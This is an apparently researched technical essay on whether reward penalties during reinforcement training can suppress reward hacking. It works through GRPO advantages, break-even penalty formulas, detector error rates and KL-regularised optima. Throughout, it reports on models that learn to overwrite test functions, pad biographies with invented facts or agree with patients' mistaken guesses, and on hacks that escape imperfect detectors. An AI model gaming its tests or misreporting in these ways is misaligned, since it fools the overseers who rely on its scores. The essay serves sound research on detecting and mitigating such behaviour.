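# Can penalties in reinforcement training suppress a strongly rewarded behaviour?

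## Rewards, penalties and what counts as suppression

In reinforcement training, a developer has a language model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjustment depends only on the reward, so if an attempt scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, training strengthens the exploit just as it would a good answer. The simplest countermeasure is a penalty, which subtracts some amount from the reward whenever the developer detects the unwanted behaviour. This may not eliminate the behaviour, because the reward that produced it is still in place.

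### How reinforcement training changes a model

Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy, such as a program or a reply to a patient's question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reinforcement training with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to predict the next word of example texts. Reinforcement training works on entire responses and can also push the model away from bad ones. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check such as software tests.

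A rollout's reward is good or poor only compared with other attempts at the same task. A score of 3.5 is good if most attempts score 0.5 and poor if most score 10. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. They make a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Older algorithms train a separate network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), its successes include the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other:

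advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of sixteen rollouts where one scores 3.5 and fifteen score 0.5, the mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the high scorer has an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. If eight rollouts score 3.5 and eight score 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Only the relative sizes of the differences within the group matter.

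When all sixteen rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. GRPO also gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, whatever that step contributed to the outcome, so a penalty for one bad line of code also falls on the good lines around it. *FIPO* (2026) sets out to address this limitation.

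The algorithm then uses the advantages to change the parameters, raising the probability of the better rollouts and lowering that of the worse ones. Clipping limits how much changing any one probability can improve the objective in a single update. The KL term penalises differences between the policy and a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement training. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The KL term works against any new habit, good or bad, and helps to preserve any bad habit the reference model already has.

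### Reward hacking and a coding task with a loophole

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to the gap between what developers want, which they cannot measure directly, and the proxy that they can compute. Under strong optimisation, the policy moves towards answers that score well on the proxy but are not what developers want. Their survey covers padding answers (evaluators tend to favour length), flattery, fabricating reasoning, manipulating a judge and rewriting tests. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an equally broad definition that includes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

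Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a coding task in which one such hack is very rare at first and becomes more frequent during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on programming problems of medium and hard difficulty. A solution earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for a valid format. The prompt names the function that runs the tests but does not mention that the model can replace it. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, that definition replaces the original, and a program that solves nothing can still earn the full 3.5.

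Before training, hacks and attempted hacks together made up 0.09% of answers. The researchers then ran GRPO for 200 steps without a penalty, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of sixteen. Hacking became dominant after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every run. On test problems, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases they solved the problem but still replaced the test function, so they replaced it in about 93% of answers. Models trained the same way with the loophole closed almost never hacked. The test problems also used other names for the function, so the model had not merely memorised one name.

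Even at the starting rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains an attempted hack about once every four or five steps. Some of these attempts fail. One that succeeds on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve may be the only high-scoring rollout in its group, in which case it gets the advantage of +3.87 from the example above. The update makes later hacks a little more likely, and those can be reinforced in the same way.

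*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the work to ten runs per setting and to 400 steps on the coding task. Every unpenalised run on the standard problems ended in hacking, despite a KL term with a weight of 0.001.

### What "strongly rewarded" can mean

A behaviour can be strongly rewarded because it raises the reward by a large amount. Wong and colleagues created such a case in a biography-writing task that rewarded correctness, detail and quality, by doubling the weight of detail. The model began to fill its biographies with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1 while its correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, and its total reward under the doubled weighting rose from 1.26 to 2.42. Adding true facts would have earned even more, but the model did not learn to do that. A penalty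 has to be large enough to cancel the gain from inventing facts, and it has to be larger the more often the detector misses them.

In the coding task, by contrast, an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward of 3.5. The hack dominates because the model can use it on problems that it cannot solve. Qwen3-4B began with a success rate of about 20% on the standard training problems. When Wong and colleagues substituted an easier set, with a starting rate of 49%, the share of unpenalised runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. In their medical task, the model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference reply and only 0.5 for the hack, agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess, yet it still learned to agree with the patient.

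Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also found that hacking depends on how much reward models can earn honestly. They gave two other small models a similar coding task, with rewards of 3 and 0.5 and permission to rewrite the tests. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, mostly without success. They then turned to honest solutions for a while, earned little on the harder problems, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. On easier problems, one of the two models stayed honest. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update, and the tighter the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. This is better evidence than the comparison of easy and hard problems, because it kept the problems the same and changed only the supply of honest reward.

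When a behaviour such as hacking is easy to reach, a bigger penalty may not solve the problem. The penalty can outweigh the reward for hacking, but it cannot make honest solutions easier to find, and a model that seldom finds them has little else to be rewarded for.

A behaviour also grows stronger with practice. By step 200 the model in the coding task replaces the test function in 93% of its answers, including answers that would have passed the real tests. *Steering RL Training* reports that in some runs correct answers of this kind then declined in favour of pure hacks. The hack earns the same reward at step 200 as at step 1, but the policy now produces few rollouts without it, and GRPO can only strengthen alternatives that appear in the sample. A penalty applied from the start of training has to keep a rare behaviour rare, while one introduced at step 200 has to reverse an established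 one. Success in the first case is therefore little evidence that a penalty would work in the second.

### Penalties, detectors and the alternatives

The simplest penalty changes the reward from r to r − λd, where λ is the size of the penalty and d is 1 if the detector flags the rollout and 0 otherwise. *Steering RL Training* sets λ equal to the reward for passing the tests, so a flagged hack scores 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that is validly formatted but fails the tests.

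The detector can be an exact rule, a second model that reads the output, or a probe, which is a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations. In the coding task, the exact rule runs the real tests and flags an answer that passes only its own tests. It does not flag a correct answer that also replaces the test function, so a penalty based on this rule does not directly punish the wider habit of replacing tests. Developers will seldom have such a rule outside a laboratory, and with a fallible detector they must choose between missing more unwanted behaviour and wrongly flagging more acceptable behaviour. The detection rate is the share of unwanted rollouts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable rollouts that it flags. Wong and colleagues measured both rates on coding answers, using a probe trained on examples of deception. At a strict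 threshold, the probe caught 13% of hacks and wrongly flagged under 1% of other answers. At a lenient threshold, it caught 88% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 40% of other answers.

A penalty is one of several ways to intervene, and the differences matter for reading the experiments:

- A reward penalty lowers the score of a flagged rollout before the algorithm computes advantages, so its effect depends on how the other rollouts in the group scored.
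- A term in the loss, the function that training minimises, acts on the parameters without passing through the reward, as the KL term does in GRPO and as an extra KL term on the prompt alone does in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*.
- Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the update, which denies them reinforcement but does not push the policy away from them.
- Repairing the task closes the loophole, and Wu and Tang grant that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than the elaborate remedy they propose.

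Repair is the best of these options when the developer knows about the flaw and can fix it. *Steering RL Training* addresses the remaining cases, where a developer wants to train on tasks that may contain loopholes. A penalty has its own weakness there, because it gives the policy a detector to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that each component added to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

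### Three standards of success

Suppression, in the narrow sense, is a fall in how often the behaviour occurs during training. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. A developer who applies this standard needs to measure hacking independently of the detector used to apply the penalty. Otherwise, a falling count could mean either that the model hacks less or that the detector misses more of its hacks.

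Under a stricter standard, a behaviour counts as suppressed only if the intended behaviour has replaced it. A model can stop hacking by giving wrong or useless answers instead. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate when its rate of correct answers falls below half that of the untrained model, and they count such runs as failures even if no hack appears. In the coding tasks, the researchers separately measure how often the trained model hacks when the loophole is open and how many problems it solves when the loophole is closed. A single score can mislead. In the biography task, the overall score, with detail back at its normal weight, was 1.46 after unpenalised training, up from 0.96, although only 11% of the facts were found to be correct.

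The strictest standard requires the behaviour to stay away after the penalty ends. Testing the finished model with the loophole open and no detector running is only a partial check, because the model is no longer learning. A harder test resumes training on the flawed task without the penalty, so that any hack earns full reward again. Wong and colleagues treat a return to the rate before training, 0.09%, as full mitigation. That is a sensible target for most purposes, but the coding task gives a reason to want the harder test, because the unpenalised runs started from the same rate and within about a hundred steps hacks outnumbered correct answers.

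## Theory: how large a penalty has to be

To remove the incentive for a behaviour, a penalty must be larger than the extra reward the behaviour earns over the best alternative. If a hack earns 3.0 more than an honest attempt and the detector never errs, any penalty above 3.0 is enough. Real detectors miss some unwanted rollouts and flag some acceptable ones, and both kinds of error increase the penalty required.

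### The break-even penalty

Suppose that the unwanted behaviour earns a reward of G, and that the best alternative the model can manage earns a smaller amount, V, on average. Each flag costs P. Let d be the detection rate (a rate from here on, not the mark on a single rollout) and f the false-positive rate. On average the behaviour then earns G − dP and the alternative earns V − fP. The alternative is ahead when V − fP > G − dP. If d is greater than f, this means

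P > (G − V) / (d − f)

The right-hand side is the break-even penalty. It grows with the behaviour's advantage and shrinks as the detector gets better at telling the two kinds of rollout apart. If d equals f, the penalty lowers both averages by the same amount and cannot change their order. If d is below f, a larger penalty favours the unwanted behaviour.

In the coding task, a hack earns 3.5 and an honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0.5. A 90%-accurate detector, simulated by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random, has d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Under a penalty of 3.0, a flagged hack falls to 0.5 and a missed one keeps its 3.5, so hacks average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A failed honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so hacking still earns more on average when the model cannot solve the problem.

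In the researchers' 2025 experiments, hacking became common in one of three runs with this detector. At around step 50, a few hacks escaped detection and raised the average reward for hacks above the average for all rollouts, so the update reinforced hacking. By around step 100, hacks made up about 20% of the batch and their average reward had settled at the expected 0.8. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered that average to −0.10, and they think this would probably have prevented the failure.

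The paper's calculation omits false positives among the failed honest attempts. If the detector flags a tenth of these too, they average a reward of 0.2 under a penalty of 3.0, and the break-even penalty is 3.0 / 0.8 = 3.75, compared with 3.33 without false positives. A penalty of 4.0 is enough in both cases, though it also takes more reward from each honest attempt the detector wrongly flags.

### Stronger models need smaller penalties

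If a model can solve some of the problems, honest attempts can have a higher average reward than hacks. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out. They calculate that, at this rate and with the same detector and penalty, the average reward is about 1.25 for honest attempts and 0.8 for hacks.

They attribute the figure of 1.25 to penalties on the 10% of correct attempts that the detector flags by mistake, but those penalties would give about 1.45. Before any penalty, honest attempts average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55, and penalising a tenth of the correct ones lowers that by about 0.1. The average falls to 1.25 only if the detector penalises a tenth of all honest attempts, including the failed ones, as flipping labels at random would also do. Hacking has a lower average reward than honest attempts on either calculation. The break-even penalty for this model is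 1.95 / 0.8, or about 2.44, so a penalty of 3.0 is enough.

The table below gives the break-even penalty at four solve rates, including the untrained model's rates on the standard problems (20%) and the easy set (49%). It covers the simulated detector and two real ones, a judge and a probe. For the real detectors, it uses the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training. The judge, a much larger language model (Qwen3 235B), caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. The probe, at its standard threshold, caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6%.

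| Share of problems solved | Average honest reward before penalties | Break-even, simulated 90% detector | Break-even, judge | Break-even, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.70 | 7.25 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 3.00 | 3.76 | 5.80 |
| 35% | 1.55 | 2.44 | 3.06 | 4.71 |
| 49% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

The standard penalty in these experiments was 3.0. With the two real detectors, that is too small in every row except the judge's last row. In the other rows, hacking would have increased the model's expected reward even if it had never learned to evade detection.

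Changing a detector's threshold moves d and f together, and the break-even penalty depends on the gap between them. At the probe's strict threshold, which catches only 13% of hacks, a penalty would have to exceed about 25 to make hacking worse than a failed honest attempt. At its lenient threshold, a penalty of about 6.2 would be enough. But this smaller penalty would lower the average reward for an honest attempt by about 2.5, compared with 0.2 for the larger penalty at the strict threshold.

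When the two rates are close, the required penalty becomes very large. In one setting of the medical task, the probe flagged 18% of the replies that agreed with a patient's mistake and 10.4% of those that didn't. To cancel a gain of 0.5, the penalty would have to be about 6.6, more than six times the reward for a correct reply.

A solve rate is also an average over problems, and a model can behave differently on each one. A hack gains nothing on a problem the model always solves. On a problem it never solves, the first row of the table applies, and with a penalty of 3.0 and the 90% detector, the expected reward is still 0.8 for a hack and 0.2 for an honest attempt. The model therefore gets the most reward by solving the problems it can and hacking the rest. To prevent this, a developer has to make the penalty large enough for the hardest problems in the training set or remove those problems.

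Partial credit can also narrow the gap. If the model earned 3.0 times the fraction of tests passed, an honest attempt that passed half of them would score 2.0, and the break-even penalty with the 90% detector would fall from 3.75 to about 1.9. Wong and colleagues tried denser rewards but report no clear result, so the benefit has not been demonstrated in this task.

### The best policy under a KL term

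If reward were all that mattered, the best policy would always choose whichever behaviour earned more. The KL term makes the optimum less extreme by holding the policy near the reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β is the weight of the KL term. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best on this objective. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Setting the derivative for each answer y to zero, with the condition that all probabilities sum to one, gives

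log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y) / β + constant

Here π(y) is the answer's probability under the best policy, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and R(y) is its reward after any penalty. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects this result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

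Under this formula, the odds between two answers equal their odds under the reference model, multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). If the detector applies a penalty of P every time the unwanted answer occurs, the penalty therefore divides the odds of that answer by exp(P / β).

Take a coding problem that the model cannot solve, so that it can only hack for 3.5 or fail honestly for 0.5. Let the reference model hack 0.1% of the time, and let β be 0.3, a value chosen purely for illustration. With a perfect detector, the best policy hacks at these rates:

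| Penalty | Share of hacks under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% |
| 1.5 | 12.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 0.0007% |

Each further 1.5 of penalty divides the odds of hacking by about 148, but no finite penalty brings them to zero. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching models, another type of generative model, proves more generally that when the reward is bounded, the best policy gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce. If the penalty is later set back to zero and the reference model is the same, the best policy again hacks 95.7% of the time, however large the penalty used to be.

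A penalty of 3.0, the break-even amount for a perfect detector, returns the hack to its reference probability. A fallible detector whose errors are random has the same effect at its own break-even penalty, where the exponent (G − V − (d − f)P) / β is zero. A smaller penalty lets the behaviour grow beyond its reference rate relative to the alternative, and a larger one pushes it below that rate.

The penalty needed therefore depends on the reference model. If a developer started from a model that already hacked 79% of the time and used it as the reference, a penalty of 3.0 would leave the rate at 79%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take a penalty of about 5.5.

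The KL term in the coding experiments was much weaker than in this example, with a weight of 0.001. With that value as β, a reward advantage of only 0.007 would raise a hack's probability from 0.1% to 50%. This number does not carry over exactly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, but such a weak term would barely discourage a hack worth 3.0. In that task, a small increase in the penalty around the break-even point should therefore be enough to change the policy from nearly always hacking to almost never hacking.

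Under the formula, a detector that always misses one kind of hack can suppress hacking far less than one that misses the same share at random. With β = 0.3 and a penalty of 3.0 as before, suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and never flags honest work. If it misses hacks at random, every hack earns 0.8 on average and the best policy hacks about 0.3% of the time. If it instead always misses one kind, which makes up a tenth of the reference model's hacks, and catches all the others, that kind keeps its full reward of 3.5 and the best policy hacks about 69% of the time. A larger penalty would not reduce hacks of that kind, because the detector never catches them.

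The two detectors catch the same share of the reference model's hacks, so a test of accuracy before training would not show a difference between them. The calculation fits a result from Wong and colleagues, whose simulated detectors with random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy.

### Delayed penalties and penalties that cancel out

In a task with many steps, such as editing a set of files, the consequence of an action may come much later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) extends the break-even argument to this case. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of rewards the further in the future they lie. After an unsafe action, the agent reaches an unsafe state within at most H steps, and until then it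 can earn up to r_max per step. Safe behaviour earns at least r_min per step. The worst safe course is better than the best unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Delay, like a low detection rate, shrinks the penalty the agent expects when it chooses an action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 1.73 for a delay of 100 steps. If C exceeds the threshold, the best policy always takes safe actions. This assumes that every violation is penalised and that the agent always has a safe option. To set C this way, the developer must know the reward limits and the delay in advance, whereas *ROSARL* (2023) lets the agent estimate a sufficient penalty as it learns.

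Some penalties do not change the best policy at any size. Research on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, explains why. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which shaping went wrong. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

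Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen illustrates the difference with a short track on which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +100. If moves towards the goal earn a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn +1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back loses those 3, and the pair of moves earns −2, the same as without shaping.

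The proof uses the value of an action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action in each state therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy.

A penalty has this form if it subtracts points when the agent enters a suspicious state and returns them when the agent leaves. For example, a coding agent might lose 3 points when it alters a test file and get them back when it moves to the next step. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards over a complete rollout add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the task. If GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward, the penalty cancels out of the advantages. To discourage the behaviour, the penalty has to lower the rollout's final score.

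Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other penalties can still leave it unchanged. For example, if a penalty permanently lowers the score but is too small to cancel the hack's advantage, the hack remains the best choice.

Potential-based penalties can still affect how learning starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with different estimates of its actions' values. The result applies to algorithms that store such estimates, which GRPO does not. In those algorithms, a refundable penalty changes the starting point but not the incentives.

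### Minimum rewards

Many reward functions have a minimum, and a penalty cannot push a score below it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses two such functions. In one experiment, a model receives a reward of up to 1 for producing a particular film quotation. Surplus text reduces the reward in proportion to its length until it fills half the permitted length. The reward is then 0.5, and adding more text does not reduce it further.

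In the other experiment, a model earns partial credit for the steps of a mathematics problem. It loses 0.3 for repeating itself without reaching the answer and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer format, but its score cannot fall below zero. A rollout that completes the first three steps has earned 0.20. If it then starts repeating itself, it loses only that 0.20, and omitting the answer format as well does not lower its score further.

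A floor of this kind can prevent any penalty from reaching the break-even point if the detector misses some cases, although a penalty can still remove the behaviour's entire gain if the detector is perfect. Suppose the coding task had a minimum reward of 0.5, the score for a failed honest attempt. A flagged hack would then score 0.5 under any penalty of 3.0 or more. With a 90% detection rate, hacks would average 0.8 even if the developer raised the penalty further. The proposed penalty of 4.0 has its full effect only if a flagged hack can score −0.5.

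A minimum of zero would be low enough in this case, because with a penalty of 3.5 or more, hacks would average 0.35, while failed honest attempts would average 0.45 after false positives. Whether a minimum is low enough depends on how far it is below the worst honest score.

### Why training may not reach the best policy

These conditions describe where training would end if it found the best policy, but they do not guarantee that it will. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising reward with a KL term is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum given above. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate from a limited sample of rollouts how to minimise this divergence.

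Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of the quotation by the same factor for any model with the same reward and the same β. In the film quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how often each model produced the quotation before training. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B started at 0.00% in 10,000 samples and was still at 0.00% afterwards. A low starting rate can also keep a hack rare, as well as an honest solution that ought to replace it.

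The results of the 2025 coding experiments also departed from the theory. With a 70%-accurate simulated detector and a penalty of 3.0, a hack receives an average reward of 1.4, which is more than with the 90% detector. Yet the run with the 90% detector was the only penalised one in which hacking rose above 20%. Hacks are very rare at the start, so the outcome probably depended on whether enough undetected ones happened to appear early. A penalty below break-even can therefore appear to work in a short run.

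## Theory: how a reward penalty acts on a behaviour that already dominates

A penalty above break-even makes the alternative the better choice, but training can take a very long time to shift the policy towards it. The size of each shift depends on how often the policy already produces the behaviour. When almost every rollout shows the behaviour, the sample contains few or no rollouts without it for comparison, and a larger penalty often makes no difference.

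### The update slows as the behaviour takes over

Suppose that at some point in a rollout the policy has two options, such as replacing the test function or leaving it alone. The unwanted option has the logit z₁ and the alternative has z₂. The softmax function turns these raw scores into probabilities, so the probability of the unwanted option is

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Let R₁ be the average reward of the unwanted option after any penalty, and R₂ that of the alternative. The policy then earns pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂ on average. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on this average. A small rise in z₁ raises p at the rate p(1 − p), which gives

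change in z₁ = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₂)

The other logit moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. A penalty above break-even makes R₁ − R₂ negative, so p falls, but the size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the update is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5, and about 250 times smaller at 0.999.

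With small steps and a constant reward gap, reducing a behaviour's probability from 99% to 50% takes about 18 times as many steps as reducing it from 79% to 50%. Nearly nine tenths of the steps from 99% to 50% are spent getting down to 90%. The slowdown is symmetrical, so a behaviour that is still rare also grows slowly.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same factor for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. They count it as an advantage because wrong answers still contain ordinary grammar, and penalising a wrong answer hardly changes tokens to which the model already gives a probability near 1. But the factor depends only on probability, so it also protects an established hack.

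### The alternative has to appear in the sample

The formula averages over many rollouts, which contribute very unequally. Suppose p = 0.99, the alternative earns 1 more reward than the unwanted behaviour, and the baseline is the policy's average reward. A rollout with the unwanted behaviour then has an advantage of only −0.01, because nearly all the rollouts it is compared with are equally bad, while a rollout with the alternative has an advantage of +0.99. In a hundred rollouts, the 99 unwanted ones together lower z₁ by about 0.01 (in units of the learning rate), and the one with the alternative lowers it by about 0.98.

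When 99% of rollouts show the behaviour, 99% of the expected correction comes from the 1% that don't. If a batch contains none of that 1%, the baseline equals the penalised score and the penalty has no effect on the update.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests the extreme case. To write to a protected file, an agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes, including one that gave a bonus for reading the file. With a single demonstration added, the model solved new instances perfectly. A coding agent ran these experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, so independent replication would be valuable, though the update rule predicts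 the failure without a demonstration.

Demonstrations may work less well if the policy gives them very low probability. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that an example improves a policy roughly in proportion to the probability the policy already gives it. They therefore train the model on its own explanations of known correct answers, and report better results than with expert-written solutions. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) instead give good examples full weight however unlikely they are under the current policy, which can raise the probability of a rare success faster.

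Le Roux and colleagues also point out that when a simple policy-gradient method reuses a stored rollout with a negative reward, it can keep lowering that rollout's probability without limit, long after the policy has stopped producing it. This damaged accuracy in their tests on school mathematics with an eight-billion-parameter model. Fresh sampling avoids the problem because a behaviour that has become rare seldom appears in the data. A developer who introduces a penalty late and applies it to stored rollouts full of the old behaviour doesn't have this protection. The algorithm that Le Roux and colleagues propose provides it by giving a bad example less weight as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it.

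The slowdown at high p does not affect every kind of reinforcement learning. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the reward of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a hack has an estimate of 3.5 and the alternative 0.5, and a penalty of 4.0 reduces the hack's actual reward to −0.5. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the observed reward, the hack's estimate falls below the alternative's on the 14th attempt. The agent then switches almost completely. With a penalty of 10.0 the switch comes after four attempts, and with a penalty of 3.0 it never comes, because the hack's estimate approaches 0.5 from above. The hack's dominance speeds up the switch, because an agent that chooses the hack nearly every time soon makes 14 penalised attempts. The switch can take much longer if the agent has rarely tried the alternative and rates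 it too low.

### Groups in which every rollout is penalised

In GRPO, a penalty can act on the behaviour only if the alternative appears in the same group. If all sixteen rollouts show the behaviour and incur the same penalty, the penalty has no effect. At p = 0.99, this happens in 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, of groups. At p = 0.79, the hack rate that Wong and colleagues measured on the coding task after unpenalised training, it happens in about 2% of groups.

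The 2% figure holds only if the hack rate is the same on every problem. If the model hacked 99% of the time on half the problems and 59% on the other half, the average would still be 79%, but about 43% of groups would contain only hacks. Nearly all of these groups would come from the first half, where the penalty is most needed.

Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain an exception, though they take correspondingly more computation. At p = 0.99, the share of groups without an exception falls from 85% with 16 rollouts to 53% with 64 and 8% with 256.

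Some training methods discard uniform groups, including the algorithm for mathematical reasoning in *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. This avoids useless updates but doesn't supply the missing reward signal. On one set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi found that 65% of GRPO's iterations had no reward signal because every rollout had failed. DAPO, which samples again when this happens, reduced the share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many rollouts as it used. Scoring individual steps as well as the final result reduced the share to 8%.

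Li and Shi conclude that penalties on individual actions reliably create differences between rollouts in a group, because some rollouts take the bad action and others do not. This holds early in training, before one action dominates. Once all sixteen rollouts take the bad action, penalizing it adds no more variation than penalizing the whole rollout.

Two papers on mathematical reasoning make uniform groups count by abandoning the group baseline in that case. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives every rollout in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, starting from −1 and adjusted for the model's uncertainty. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) makes the penalty grow with the model's confidence in the wrong answer, in proportion to

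π / (γ − π)

where π is the answer's average probability per token and γ is a constant that the developer tunes. With γ set to 1 for illustration, an answer of one token receives a penalty of 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 99 at a probability of 0.99. Each sampled answer's effect on its own logit also carries the factor 1 − π, so the product is 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. A rule of this kind could remove the slowdown for a dominant behaviour, although the paper applies it to wrong answers and not to hacks.

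Missed detections also create reward differences in a uniform group, but these differences favour the hacks that the detector missed. If all sixteen responses in a group are hacks and the detector misses two, each missed hack gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. These updates cancel out over many groups if the misses are random, but if the missed hacks share a feature, training makes hacks with that feature more likely.

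### Why the size of the penalty can cancel

Even when a group does contain an exception, a larger penalty may not produce a larger update. Chen and colleagues give GRPO's advantages for a group with only two reward levels. If a share s of the rollouts has the higher score, the advantages are

higher score: +√((1 − s) / s)

lower score: −√(s / (1 − s))

The rewards do not appear in these expressions, so a single unpenalised rollout among sixteen has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26, whether the penalty leaves their rewards 0.1 or 100 below that rollout's.

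In one example group from the coding task, fifteen rollouts are flagged hacks and one is an honest attempt that fails the tests. With a penalty of 2.9, the hacks score 0.6 and the honest attempt scores 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the hacks and gives the honest attempt an advantage of −3.87. With a penalty of 3.0, all sixteen rollouts score 0.5 and the group has no effect. With a penalty of 3.1, the signs reverse and the honest attempt gets +3.87, and a penalty of 30 has the same effect.

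Near the break-even point, this makes training sensitive to trivial differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem. When two parts of a reward offset each other, the standard deviation of their sum can shrink towards zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. If the developer in the coding example combined a penalty of 3.0 with a bonus of 0.01 for short answers, one short hack could receive the full +3.87.

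Dividing by the standard deviation helps against a dominant behaviour in one respect, because it gives a rare exception a large advantage. The table compares the plain update with GRPO for groups of sixteen with two reward levels. The figures for the plain update assume a reward gap of 1. The last column gives the average fall in the behaviour's logit, in units of the learning rate, including groups with no effect.

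| Share of rollouts with the behaviour | Plain update, p(1 − p) | Groups with no exception | Average GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.48 |
| 79% | 0.17 | 2% | 0.38 |
| 93% | 0.065 | 31% | 0.20 |
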